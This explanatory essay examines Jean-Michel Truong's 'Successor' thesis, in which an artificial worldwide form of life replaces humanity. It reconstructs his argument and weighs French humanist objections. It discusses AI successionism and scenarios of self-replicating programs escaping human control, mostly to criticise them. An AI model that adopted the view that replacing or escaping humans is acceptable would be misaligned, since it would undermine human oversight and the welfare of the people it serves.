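# Jean-Michel Truong's "Successor" thesis and AI successionism

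## Truong, his novel Le Successeur de pierre, and the ideas behind the essay

In his essay *Totalement inhumaine* ("Totally Inhuman", 2001), the French writer Jean-Michel Truong argued that a worldwide artificial form of life would take over from humanity as the bearer of intelligence and evolution. He called it the Successor (*le Successeur*). Some people now hold that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity, a view recently named AI successionism. Truong did not use that name in 2001, and predicting a replacement is different from welcoming one. Whether he was a precursor of this view depends first on what he wrote and when. The Successor first appeared in his novel *Le Successeur de pierre*, published two years before the essay.

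### Truong and his books

According to Author Wars' bibliographic database page *Jean-Michel Truong*, the writer's legal name is Jean-Michel Charles Xuân Truong Ngoc, and he was born on 16 April 1950 in Wasselonne, Alsace. He attended school and university in Strasbourg and has worked as a writer and lecturer, according to LibraryThing's *Jean-Michel Truong*, a page that users can edit.

The evidence that Truong knew AI professionally comes from Hervé-Pierre Lambert, a literary scholar at Kyushu University. In *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain* (2009), an article on French fiction about what might come after humanity, Lambert picks out five writers (Truong, Maurice Dantec, Michel Houellebecq, Pierre Bordage and Serge Lehman) and calls Truong the only scientist among them, a specialist in artificial intelligence. He names no employer, post or piece of research, so the article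 doesn't show what kind of AI Truong worked on. This matters somewhat because someone who wrote rule-based programs in the 1980s would have had different grounds for a forecast than someone who trained neural networks.

Lambert dates Truong's novel *Reproduction interdite* ("Reproduction Prohibited") to 1989. It is set in a factory in Alsace that produces human clones. Truong draws an explicit parallel with the concentration camps, and the story ends with the systematic slaughter of every clone. *Le Successeur de pierre* followed ten years later. Author Wars' *Le successeur de pierre* lists a 542-page first edition from the Paris publisher Denoël, with a legal deposit date of April 1999. The novel won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French prize for science fiction and fantasy, in the French-language novel category. BDFI, a database of French-language science fiction, dates the award to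 2000.

*Totalement inhumaine* followed in 2001, published by Les Empêcheurs de penser en rond. Then came another novel, *Eternity Express*, published by Albin Michel in 2003, according to Author Wars. LibraryThing also lists *Reprendre – Ni sang ni dette*.

Gallimard reissued both of the earlier novels in paperback. The Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense catalogue lists a 2012 printing of *Le successeur de pierre* in the Folio Science-fiction series. It has 638 pages, but in a smaller format, so the extra length need not mean extra text. Author Wars marks the April 2015 edition of *Reproduction interdite* as revised, so quotations from it should be checked against the original before being used to show what Truong thought in 1989. Lambert cites the 2001 edition of the essay.

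### The Successor as a character in fiction

The title is a pun. "The successor of Peter" is a traditional French way of referring to the pope, but *pierre* with a small *p* means stone, and the catalogues print it that way. Read literally, the title announces a successor made of stone, which suits a being of mineral rather than flesh. (Lambert prints the capital, and so loses half the joke.)

Lambert treats the novel as a fictional account of the being that the essay defines, a new form of life able to succeed humans as the home of consciousness. He does not retell the plot, but he reports that Truong, like Houellebecq and Dantec, imagines a future in which a conquering Islam sets off conflict between civilisations. Lambert compares all three to a fictional staging of Samuel Huntington's theory that such conflicts would dominate world politics. Truong's Successor therefore belongs to a violent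 future rather than the prosperous one that technology enthusiasts tend to describe.

If Lambert is right that French writing on this subject is usually gloomy, the darkness of this novel is weak evidence of Truong's own feelings. Lambert says such novels continue an old national habit of denouncing progress and decadence, and that much of the anger in them is directed at present-day France. He does, however, call Truong a sombre prophet.

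Truong's choice of an artificial successor is more distinctive. Dantec and Houellebecq both imagine biological heirs descended from human beings. In Dantec's *Babylon Babies*, also of 1999, a young woman with schizophrenia gives birth to genetically altered twins who begin the next stage of evolution. In Houellebecq's *La Possibilité d'une île* (2005), the heirs are clones whose makers have nearly abolished eating and reproduction.

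Lambert says that "Successor" is Truong's word for the "Singularity", the term the American writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil use for the point at which machines run by artificial intelligence overtake the human world and succeed it. That seems slightly inaccurate, because the definition Lambert quotes describes a form of life, which can spread for decades without any single moment of overtaking. If a date predicted for the Singularity passes without an explosion of machine intelligence, that counts against the prediction much more than it counts against Truong's thesis.

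Tony Thorström, another literary scholar, gave the novel a less gloomy reading in a 2017 article in the journal *Iris*. He draws on the philosopher Félix Guattari and the theorists Mark B. N. Hansen and Brian Rotman to ask how information and communication technologies help form the posthuman body and its power to act. He concludes that Truong invites readers to give up a human-centred and dualist view, which treats mind and body as separate, in favour of an "ontology of emergence". This is an account of what exists in terms of properties that arise from the interaction of parts and that no part has alone.

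Thorström had already used the phrase in 2014, in *La notion de « livre de la vie » d'un point de vue littéraire*, to oppose the belief that DNA explains the whole human being. A scientist in Houellebecq's novel asserts that a person is matter plus information, and that the information rests entirely on DNA, but later has to admit that individuality and memory form over a lifetime. The novel's clones confirm this. They inherit the body of their original, a comedian named Daniel, but the attempt to transfer his memory fails, and they have to learn who he was by reading the life story he wrote. In Thorström's view, body, history, language and other people produce the person together, and none of them is enough alone. Applied to *Le Successeur de pierre*, this suggests that a human being who lives through a network is partly a product of that network and had no finished self before connecting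 to it.

This reading does not fit easily with Truong's own definition. His French word for the dwelling of consciousness is *habitacle*, which also means the cabin of a car or the cockpit of an aircraft. The word suggests an occupant who could move from one vehicle to another, which is close to the dualism that Thorström thinks the novel leaves behind. Perhaps the novel and the essay differ here, or perhaps the word is only a figure of speech. Thorström also interprets the book through theorists from outside it, so his article is better evidence of how the text can be read than of what Truong had in mind.

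### The novel as evidence

The novel is at least good evidence that by April 1999 Truong had imagined an artificial heir to humanity and built a long story around it. Any claim about who had the idea first has to account for that date.

Readers cannot establish from *Le Successeur de pierre* that Truong believed in the Successor, let alone that he wanted it. His earlier novel, *Reproduction interdite*, ends with the killing of all the clones, and the parallel with the camps makes it absurd to read that ending as a recommendation. The same caution applies to the later novel, even where a reader who knows the essay feels sure of hearing Truong's own voice.

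There is more disagreement over whether fiction can tell us anything about how likely such a future is. Lambert quotes the philosopher Yves Michaud, who believes that most of the newest thinking on these subjects now comes from science fiction and certain artists rather than from philosophers or experts. He also quotes the researcher Marina Maestrutti, who sees a story of this kind as working like a thought experiment, following a scientific logic without anyone carrying out the experiment. This defence is reasonable but limited, because a thought experiment can show what follows from a set of assumptions, or that they conflict, but not how often they come true.

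Each further twist makes a plot less likely to come true. If a plot needs four independent things to happen, each with an even chance, the whole sequence has a probability of one in sixteen, or about 6%. Yet the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a more general one that includes it.

Dantec makes a stronger claim for novelists. He points out that space travel was a literary myth before it was a programme, and he thinks writers who create myths help to produce reality. If he is right, a novel about the Successor could make a Successor more likely by giving engineers something to aim at. Showing such an influence would require finding engineers who had read Truong.

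Lambert also draws on an old philosophical worry about stories that do away with the body, taken from Paul Ricœur by way of the American philosopher Don Ihde. Ricœur separates literary fictions, which vary almost everything about a life but keep the human body as it is, from technological fictions, which vary the body too. Lambert puts all posthuman fiction in the technological group. Our sense of who survives a story, and whether the ending is good for them, comes from lives with bodies like ours. It is hard to know how far to trust that sense when a story removes the body, and a novel about an artificial heir relies on it heavily.

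### The basic terms

Transhumanism is the programme of improving human beings through technology, possibly until they are no longer human. In *Ouverture*, the theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2025) describes it as a "philosophy" (his quotation marks) that aims to enhance human beings until they are immortal or nearly so. A drug that let people live to 150 would be a transhumanist success. The French engineer Jean Coutrot was using the word in 1939.

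Posthumanism has two meanings in French debate. It can mean the expectation that other beings will come after humans, as in a story where machines inherit the Earth. Lambert uses "posthuman" in this sense, for the passage to a new species that humans might produce and that would replace them. The word can also mean criticism of the idea that humans are the measure of everything. Someone who asks why only human interests should count when a city drains a marsh is a posthumanist in this second sense.

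Herbrechter, who belongs to the critical camp, concedes in *Posthumanisme critique* (2025) that the "post" is ambiguous between "after the human" and "after humanism". He prefers to treat posthumanism as a continuing rereading of humanism, with no clean break. In *Humanisme post et trans* (2025), he observes that many transhumanists regard the posthuman as the end product of their own programme, which is why the public takes "posthumanism" and "transhumanism" for near-synonyms.

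Two further terms, "replicator" and "meme", come from evolutionary theory. A replicator is anything that is copied with variation, so that some versions spread more than others. Genes are the standard example. A meme, as the biologist Richard Dawkins defined it in 1976, is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a recipe or a superstition, regarded as a replicator.

A chain letter shows how little the process requires. Suppose two versions start in equal numbers. Each week the first leaves an average of 1.1 copies for each existing one, and the second, which adds a threat of bad luck, leaves 1.2. After a year the second outnumbers the first by (1.2/1.1) to the power of 52, or about ninety to one. The letters have no wishes, and the people who forwarded them didn't need to care which version spread more. The concept matters to discussions of a Successor because machines or programs, if they are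 replicators, could displace people without either side planning it.

Substrate independence is the claim that life or mind depends on how it is organised, not on what it is made of. Chess is independent of its substrate, since the same game can run on a wooden board or a screen, but warmth is not, since even a perfect simulation of a fire heats nobody. The dispute is over whether minds are more like chess or warmth. A programmer in *Babylon Babies*, in a passage Thorström quotes, takes the second side and insists that no intelligence can do without a body and flesh.

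Truong's definition requires the Successor to take over as the dwelling of consciousness, so it must have experiences, which is a stronger requirement than outperforming people. Outperforming people takes only intelligence, which can be tested from outside, but no test of performance settles whether a machine has experiences. One could accept as likely that machines will outperform and replace people and still think they will never be conscious, in which case humanity's heirs would experience nothing.

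### Improving humans and replacing them

Transhumanists and believers in a Successor both expect humanity as we know it to end, but they differ over who is supposed to benefit. A transhumanist drug that lets a woman live to a hundred and fifty is meant to benefit her, so the project fails if the drug kills her. Replacing humanity with a Successor can succeed completely even if every human being dies.

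The anthropologist Paul Jorion makes much the same distinction. In *Humanism and its discontents*, Jorion (2022) considers handing on our legacy to self-replicating intelligent machines, which he lists as an alternative or a complement to accepting human extinction. In the terms above, the memes would continue without the people.

Some cases fall in between. Surgeons might replace a patient's neurons one at a time with artificial parts, over twenty years, until she had no biological brain left, while she went on working and recognising her children. A believer in substrate independence would say that she had been improved, and a sceptic would say that a machine had slowly replaced her, though they would agree on every physical fact. Houellebecq's clones present the reverse difficulty, because they are flesh and have Daniel's DNA, yet Daniel is gone. The deciding factor is therefore whether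 somebody who exists now is still there afterwards, not what the heirs are made of, and Truong's definition of the Successor does not require anyone to survive in this sense.

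## What Totalement inhumaine argues

Lambert quotes Truong's definition of the Successor as a form of life able to succeed humans, but the five-step argument below is a reconstruction. It lists what someone must believe to get from that definition to the end of human rule, and Truong may have ordered or defended the steps differently.

### What kind of thing the Successor is

Truong defines the Successor by the place it takes, which leaves open what it consists of. Computers, the obvious candidate, fit badly because they don't make other computers and their owners throw them away after a few years. The software, along with the designs and ideas behind it, lasts and varies from one generation of machines to the next. Memes could also be part of the Successor, but so far they have depended on human brains, so a Successor made only of memes would die out with humanity unless machines learned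 to copy them. The best fit for a worldwide artificial form of life is probably a combination in which programs and memes spread and the network serves as their body, though Lambert's quotation doesn't confirm this.

It is also unclear whether the Successor already existed in 2001. Truong's definition only requires something *able* to take over, and roughly half a billion people were online that year, so he could have regarded the existing network as an early form of the Successor that had not yet replaced anyone. This affects how his thesis could be tested. If the Successor already existed, researchers should have been able to find something on the network that copied itself, varied and persisted regardless of what its users wanted. The absence of any such thing in 2001 counts for little if the Successor was still to come.

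The Successor must be conscious by the time it takes over, though perhaps not before. The French word *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience, and if the second meaning is included, the Successor would inherit responsibility as well as awareness. Awareness is the more natural meaning in a definition of a form of life, but a French reader would notice both meanings.

An artificial form of life needs people to make at least the first version, but it is harder to say when it could do without them. A species can spread widely while still depending on people. Wheat covers more than 200 million hectares because farmers sow it, and since domesticated wheat holds on to its ripe seeds instead of scattering them, most of it would disappear if the farmers did. Without people, a computer network would lose power much sooner than the wheat would disappear. To succeed humanity, the Successor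 would have to generate electricity, mine ore, make chips and repair itself, or control something else that did.

The title's grammar offers a small clue about what is "totally inhuman". *Inhumaine* is feminine, so it cannot describe the masculine *le Successeur*. It could describe *forme de vie* (form of life), *intelligence* or *conscience*, but also *humanité*, since all four are feminine. The adjective can mean either "not human" or "cruel". The plainest interpretation is that Truong means a life with nothing human in it, and that he was happy for readers to hear "cruel" as well. The pun in the title of his novel makes a deliberate double meaning more likely.

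### The argument in five steps

1. Life and mind depend on organisation, so they can exist in something other than flesh.
2. Natural selection acts on anything that copies itself with variation, including programs.
3. The worldwide computer network gives programs a habitat in which to spread and evolve.
4. Competition between companies and between states keeps people building this habitat, even people who would rather stop.
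5. It is acceptable, or even good, for the resulting form of life to replace humanity.

Substrate independence is a philosophical claim about what is possible. The claims about selection, the network and competition are predictions, or at least generalisations that support a prediction, and events can count for or against them. Only the claim that replacement is acceptable is a value judgement. Truong's definition commits him to substrate independence, because without it no machine could become the dwelling of consciousness, but it doesn't commit him to approving of replacement.

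### Life and mind without flesh

The question of life is the easier half of the first step. A common working definition, which NASA uses, describes life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. The word "chemical" rules out every program, but without it an evolving program could qualify. Whether to include it is largely a choice about how to use the word "life", and little about the future depends on that choice.

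Substrate independence is harder to establish for the mind. The philosopher David Chalmers defends it with a case much like that of the patient with artificial neurons. If each artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did, the patient goes on behaving as before and sincerely reports that she sees bright red. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about her own mind despite reasoning correctly, and Chalmers finds that much less plausible than her experience staying the same. Supporters of integrated information theory disagree, because the theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system. They think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a whole brain perfectly, because its circuits are wired so differently from neurons.

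Nanotechnology gives good reason to expect hybrids of human and machine, but it is a weaker argument for machine consciousness than it first appears. Crozatier (2014), in *Transhumanisme et héritage prométhéen*, a master's thesis in philosophy, describes the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. These technologies manipulate matter atom by atom, and Crozatier writes that at that scale the organic is no longer distinguishable from the inorganic, nor the human from the machine, so engineers can combine them. But a carbon atom is the same in a diamond as in a brain, so having the same atoms as a brain doesn't show that something can think. Consciousness depends on how the atoms are arranged and what they do together, and Chalmers and his opponents still disagree about this.

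Even if Chalmers is right that a machine could be conscious, the Successor might not be. Someone would still have to show that a worldwide network of programs has the right organisation, which evolution by copying might never produce.

### Selection among programs

The second step has the best evidence. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. None of these requires DNA. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray tested the idea by writing a self-copying program of 80 instructions and releasing it into Tierra, a simulated computer in which copying sometimes went wrong. Parasites that Ray had not written soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long and couldn't copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying code.

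Ray had, however, designed the environment in which Tierra's programs evolved. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program, so he created an instruction set that tolerated mutations. Tierra therefore shows that programs can evolve when somebody arranges the conditions, but not that they will evolve on computers people use for other purposes. Programs that write other programs weaken this objection, since they can make changes that work far more often than random ones.

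Here is an illustration, with invented numbers, of what selection does and doesn't explain. Two variants of a program share a network. Variant A starts with 1% of all copies and grows by 10% per generation. Its rival, B, starts with the other 99% and grows by 5%. The ratio of A to B after *n* generations is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)ⁿ

and A draws level when this equals 1:

*n* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 98.8

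So A still has only about 9% of the copies after 50 generations, and an observer could easily dismiss it. It becomes the majority after about 99 generations and reaches about 92% after 150. If a generation lasts a day, the whole change takes five months.

The formula contains only a starting share and two growth rates. The result would be the same if A were a program that detects cancer and B one that sends junk mail, or the other way round. Selection explains why A spread, but whether anyone should be glad that it did depends on facts the formula leaves out.

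One side can also become the majority without replacing its rival. If the network starts with 100 copies, B, the loser, still grows from 99 to about 12,400 over those 99 generations, a 125-fold increase. B declines in absolute numbers only if something limits the total, such as memory or electricity. Similarly, to predict that humanity will disappear, a believer in the Successor must assume that people and machines compete for something scarce that both need. They may well compete for land and energy, but that needs its own argument.

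An experiment with molecules shows that something can spread very well without having much worth. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube, leaving less and less time for copying. After 74 transfers the RNA was an excellent replicator, but it had lost 83% of its length, including what it needed to make new viruses. Consciousness might likewise disappear from a Successor that evolved under similar pressure, if it used resources and didn't help the Successor spread. In that case selection would remove a trait that Truong's definition requires.

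### The network as a habitat

In November 1988, before Truong wrote his essay, a worm written by the student Robert Morris spread rapidly over the internet and infected an estimated 6,000 computers, around a tenth of those then connected. But the worm made exact copies of itself, so there was no variation for selection to act on, and administrators removed it within days. In the 1990s Ray proposed extending Tierra across the internet as a kind of nature reserve for digital organisms. The idea of the network as a habitat was therefore a serious research proposal before it appeared in Truong's essay.

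The network also differs from a jungle because it has owners, who delete programs they dislike and copy those they find useful. A program's success therefore depends mostly on what people want from it, which looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. This isn't completely reassuring, since people also keep things that are bad for them, and a program that many businesses depend on becomes expensive to remove. Still, the third step only provides an environment for the Successor. The Successor would escape human selection only if people lost the ability or the will to switch it off.

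### Could people stop it?

The fourth step is meant to explain why they would lose the will. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a powerful system that both think is dangerous. If both hold back, each gains 3. If one builds alone, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both build, each gains 1. Each company does better by building, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against nothing), so both build and end up worse off than if they had held back, even if neither wanted that outcome.

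A government can change the result by fining anyone who builds. With a fine of 2, a company whose rival holds back gets 2 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the company loses 1 by building and gets nothing by holding back. Both companies therefore hold back. The trap exists only without an enforceable rule, so whether competition is unstoppable depends on whether governments can agree on one and detect cheating.

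Industrial cloning, the subject of *Reproduction interdite*, provides an example of restraint. In 2004 France made reproductive cloning a crime punishable by thirty years in prison, and no such industry has appeared. The comparison is limited, because a cloned baby offers no military advantage and takes decades to become useful, whereas better software brings returns almost at once. The fourth step plausibly describes strong pressure, but it doesn't establish that the process is inevitable.

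Transhumanists have particular reason to reject it. As Crozatier describes them, they want humanity to take charge of its own evolution, which would be futile if competition were already deciding the outcome. Crozatier's thesis reprints the philosopher Max More's "Letter to Mother Nature", written in August 1999, a few months after Truong's novel came out. In it, More thanks nature for its work and announces seven amendments to the human constitution, including longer lives, new senses and freedom from purely biological bodies. Someone controls every stage of the change More describes, whereas the reconstructed argument for the Successor doesn't require anyone to be in control.

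### From prediction to approval

The first four steps do not imply the fifth. The philosopher André Comte-Sponville opens his foreword to Besnier's *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023) by observing that transhumanism is a utopia for some and a dystopia for others, and in either case at least a possible future. Similarly, people can agree that the Successor is coming and be delighted or horrified by it.

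The French collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose members call themselves Luddites, describes how some people conclude that machines should take over because they are better adapted. In its account, "anthropophobes" exploit a growing self-contempt among human beings: if our machines are better adapted than we are and surpass us in every part of life, what is the point of holding on? This is an opponent's description, so it isn't evidence that Truong reasoned this way. To get from "machines are better adapted" to "machines should take over", one has to add that the better adapted deserve to inherit the world.

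That premise has bad consequences. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny self-copying robots that devour all the matter on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo". The goo would be better adapted than anything it ate, but nobody thinks it would deserve the planet. A defender could reasonably reply that the Successor differs from the goo because it is conscious, but then the Successor's claim to the planet rests on consciousness rather than adaptation.

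More's letter also undermines the premise. He complains that evolution did a "poor job" on human beings, leaving them with weak memories, tribal urges and bodies that fail just as people begin to acquire wisdom. If evolution can produce bad work, being its next product is not a reason to favor a machine.

The strongest case for approval rests on the value of experience rather than on evolution. If the Successor's experiences were richer than ours and lasted for millions of years, and if it doesn't matter whose experiences they are, a future with the Successor could contain far more good than one without it. How the replacement happens would still matter, because a humanity that dwindled over centuries as people chose to have fewer children would have suffered much less than one that machines killed. The argument is also compatible with having both kinds of mind. The Transhumanist Declaration,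 in the 2002 version that Crozatier reprints, advocates the well-being of everything that feels, whether its brain is human, artificial, posthuman or animal. Someone who accepts that principle has to care about both the Successor and the people it would displace.

Some definitions of catastrophe obscure this disagreement. Crozatier quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one whose worst outcome would exterminate all life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. If the Successor is a form of life, as Truong defines it, then it also originates on Earth and could replace every human being without meeting the first condition. Whether it met the second would depend on the original disagreement about what life's potential is for.

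### Truong's own attitude

Truong's definition is neutral about whether the takeover is good. A successor is whoever comes next, including one that nobody wanted.

Lambert's phrase "sombre prophet" gives some support to reading the essay as a warning. Crozatier quotes the philosopher Jean-Yves Goffi, who sees in the fear of technology a dread of being overtaken by our own creations, and a book about humanity's replacement is bound to stir that dread. But a warning is useful only if its audience can still act, so the more firmly Truong believed that competition makes the process impossible to stop, the less reason he would have had to warn anyone.

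The essay is also plausibly a provocation. Its publisher, Les Empêcheurs de penser en rond, takes its name from a French expression for a spoilsport, with "thinking" in place of "turning", and the title *Totalement inhumaine* is designed to annoy. This is only weak evidence, since publishers like provocative titles and an author can be both provocative and sincere.

Truong might also have welcomed the Successor only as insurance against human extinction. Crozatier observes that before the atomic bomb only individuals were mortal, but since then the whole species has had to fear for its survival. Someone with that fear could be glad to think that consciousness would continue somewhere after a nuclear war. Offering that consolation in an essay would not amount to approving of the replacement of people who could otherwise have lived.

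On this evidence, Truong predicts the takeover. His tone is probably gloomy and his title provocative, but neither the definition nor Lambert's description of him establishes that he approved of the takeover. This conclusion would change if he called the takeover good somewhere in the essay or urged readers to help it along. Scathing remarks about human beings would not be enough, because someone can despise humanity and still not want it gone.

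## French reception and the humanist objections

The ending of *Totalement inhumaine* is less neutral than its definition of the Successor. According to Lambert, Truong closes the book with the "disintegration of humanity" and an apocalypse on a cosmic scale. In the passage Lambert quotes, Truong expects a coming shock, and the "abominations" that follow it, to reveal what human beings ultimately are, just as high-energy collisions do for matter. By contrast, he writes, these events will justify the immense hope placed in the "totally inhuman figure of the Successor".

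That phrase probably settles the grammar of the title, since *figure* is a feminine noun. It also brings Truong closer to approving of the takeover. He doesn't say whose hope it is, but to write that events will justify a hope is to take a side. *Espérance*, the word he uses, is also French Christians' word for the theological virtue of hope. He may have written the sentence with distaste, but it still makes the essay hard to read as a neutral forecast. Lambert calls the ending "anti-humanist pessimism", which would suit a writer who despaired of people and hoped for whatever came next.

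### Who has discussed the essay

The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier also mentions Truong in his 2023 lecture on the future of posthumanism. He calls the essay's title "Teilhardian", after Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution was drawing minds together towards God. Olivier Rey notes, in a lecture published by the Institut Diderot (2020), that Teilhard was also an early user of the word "transhumanism". In Besnier's summary, Truong argues that evolution steadily lightens the body, until a Last Judgement at which consciousness abandons the body altogether, like a cumbersome "skiff".

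Besnier describes human beings who evolve out of their bodies, so in principle someone could survive the change, whereas in Lambert's quotations a new form of life takes over while humanity disintegrates. Truong's own words fit the second version better, though his image of consciousness in a cabin is similar enough to Besnier's skiff to explain how Besnier's version arose.

The essay has little documented reception. Lambert gives it a paragraph eight years after publication, and Besnier gives it a sentence and a footnote after twenty-two years. Thorström's 2017 article is about the novel. No review from 2001 to 2003 has turned up so far, but the French press of those years still needs a proper search. *Automates Intelligents*, which Lambert mentions as a notable French website on posthuman questions, would be a good place to start.

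Several longer books might also discuss Truong, including Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* (2009), *Humain, post-humain* (2003) by the historian of science Dominique Lecourt, and *Humain* by Monique Atlan and Roger-Pol Droit, as well as the work of Jean-Claude Guillebaud, Céline Lafontaine and Rémi Sussan. Until someone has checked them, the short list of known readers does not show that French intellectuals ignored him.

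Most of the French objections that bear on the Successor were aimed at posthumanism or transhumanism in general. Even Besnier, who names Truong, uses him as an example and doesn't argue with him. Truong could have made the replies that follow, but there is no sign that he did.

### Shame in front of machines

Besnier starts from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who in the 1950s described "Promethean shame", people's feeling that they no longer measure up to the quality and power of the things they manufacture. Anders also described a "malaise of singularity", the unhappiness of being one of a kind and therefore bound to die, when an industrial product can always be made again (the term is unrelated to the technological Singularity). He told of a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit, or find him a spare man. Besnier concludes that humanity has begun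 to devalue itself before a world that it made and that now overwhelms it.

The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre finds the same self-contempt but blames the promoters of "intelligent" machines for spreading it. The difference matters because other people can contradict promoters, whereas self-contempt produced simply by making excellent tools would grow whatever anyone said about it.

The diagnosis explains why someone might find the Successor attractive, but a person attracted for that reason could still be right that it is coming. Truong could also deny that he was ashamed in Anders's sense. Besnier distinguishes two reasons for wanting an end to the human. The first is that humans are feeble and technology will outdo them, a view he finds mostly among transhumanists. The second, which he finds among many ecologists, is that humans are harmful. The "abominations" in Truong's last pages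 belong with the second reason. He seems to be objecting there to what people do to each other, and he had already written a novel that compared a clone factory to the concentration camps.

I think this answers Besnier, but it leaves Truong with a different problem. If what happens to the victims of human abominations matters enough to condemn the species, it is strange to treat the disappearance of everyone, including those victims, as an improvement.

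Besnier had already attacked a similar idea in November 2001, the year the essay came out. In a talk at Lausanne, printed as Besnier (2002), in *La société de l'information ou la religion de l'insignifiance*, he criticised the writer Joël de Rosnay, who imagined each person as a "neuron of the Earth" in a planetary nervous system called the Cybionte. Besnier objected that anyone who accepts being a neuron must accept being interchangeable, with no meaning of their own and ready to give way to the next one. He doesn't mention Truong in the talk, but the same objection could be raised against a Successor that lived on the network.

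The complaint is only partly right. A person can be replaceable in a role and still matter. When one nurse takes over another's shift, nobody infers that the first nurse's life has no meaning. The problem arises when someone values people only for their role, and a believer in the Successor comes close to that if he cares that consciousness survives but not whose it is.

### A break rather than progress

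Transhumanists often present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. Besnier calls this a fallacy because progress, as he uses the word, is continuous and preserves humanity's chances, whereas people who await the Singularity as salvation want a rupture. A vaccine is progress in his sense because the children it saves live to benefit from it.

Truong could concede the point. Nothing in the quoted passages presents the Successor as progress for humanity, and a chapter that ends in disintegration could hardly do so. He fits the usual picture of a utopian only in part. In *De l'humain au posthumain*, Bourgois (2017) uses a definition of utopia as a fictional place where an author imagines an ideal society and thereby denounces the faults of the age. Bourgois thinks transhumanism matches this perfectly, because its supporters see technology as a way to break with the determinism that has always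 held humanity back. Truong does denounce the faults of his age, but he offers people no ideal society to live in, and if competition drives the process, humanity does not escape determinism.

Comte-Sponville raises a harder question in his foreword to Besnier's lecture. He quotes Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who says that man will be to the superhuman what the ape is to man, a joke or a painful embarrassment. Comte-Sponville asks why we should object if the change is for the better, but then asks who will decide that, and by which values. If the Successor judges itself by its own standards, its approval means little to us. If we judge it by ours, we are still relying on human values just when humans are supposed to have become dispensable. Truong's best answer is that some standards, such as the badness of pain, aren't unique to humans. This helps him argue that the Successor's life could be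 good, but not that ours should be sacrificed for it.

### Whether posthumanism despises the body

Comte-Sponville once debated Laurent Alexandre, who wrote *La mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death"). Alexandre said that people would stop dying. Comte-Sponville replied that however far medicine advanced, he would still die if someone shot him in the head. When pressed, Alexandre said the only way to be truly immortal was to dematerialise by turning the program in your brain into files and putting them in the cloud. Comte-Sponville suspects that the essence of the movement is a hatred of the body, and so of death and finitude.

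Besnier agrees, and adds that the people who want to free the mind from the body yet have no interest in the inner life, and describe humans as bundles of stimulus and response. He compares them to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose novel *Walden Two* (1948) imagined a community run by conditioning. He also recalls a transhumanist meeting in Paris where a woman protested that we are not robots, because we have consciousness. The American speaker threw up his arms and said "alas!", then explained that consciousness had become obsolete and we would have to get rid of it.

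Truong's position on this point is much further from the speaker's than Besnier's lecture suggests. A Successor that had discarded consciousness would not meet Truong's own definition. The suspicion about fear of death also fits Truong poorly, because he promises survival to nobody, whereas Alexandre's files are supposed to save Alexandre.

Truong's thesis does not imply dualism. A substrate-independent mind still needs a body of some kind, and the Successor's would consist of chips, cables and power stations. The cabin in Truong's definition does sound dualist, and he would do well to drop it, but his thesis does not depend on it.

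A narrower objection, about the body, seems better to me. Besnier thinks that rejecting posthumanism means accepting that humans are finite and valuing vulnerability again. Much of what we admire depends on vulnerability. Courage needs danger, and someone who nurses a dying parent gives up time they will never get back. A network can break down, but that alone doesn't mean it has anything to lose. Truong could answer that a conscious Successor might have dangers and griefs of its own. That is possible, but it would weaken his contrast between a totally inhuman heir and the miserable creatures it replaces.

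### What language models changed

In his 2023 lecture, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Besnier used the chatbot to illustrate a distinction between signs and signals. A sign invites another sign and so opens a dialogue, whereas a signal, such as a red light, calls for behaviour and can't be negotiated with. He argued that ChatGPT only calculates which word is statistically likely to follow another, so it strings signals together and gives us the impression of meaning. Comte-Sponville was less sure. When a magazine commissioned him to write an article about ChatGPT, he asked ChatGPT to write it and found the result flat but not stupid. He said that it has no consciousness but still does the job.

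Besnier makes two claims. The first is about what happens inside the machine, and later evidence counts against it. These models begin their training by predicting the next word, but it doesn't follow that they store only word frequencies. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had built a representation of the game because this helped it predict moves.

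This evidence has reached the French debate. La Vie des idées (2026) reviewed Thibaut Giraud's philosophical introduction to language models. Giraud argues that the models form internal representations, and he criticises writers who dismiss them too quickly, including Raphaël Enthoven and Luc Julia. The models of 2026 also do research-level mathematics, so "flat but not stupid" seems to describe an early version.

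Besnier also claims that nobody in the machine is addressing you. Evidence about Othello positions and theorems doesn't bear on that claim. Machine performance also doesn't refute his remark that humans can do things that serve no purpose, such as poetry, and can resist their own automatic reactions. He was making a risky bet if he meant that machines will never write good poems. But he may have meant that writing a poem is worth a person's time even when it is useless, and a machine that writes better poems doesn't undermine that.

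Besnier conceded a good deal about what machines could do. When an audience member suggested that engineers would always have to make the parts, he cited military drones. Seven or eight years earlier, he said, everyone had assumed that a soldier steered them, but now some took initiatives. He considered machines that make machines, which Truong's Successor requires, not completely implausible.

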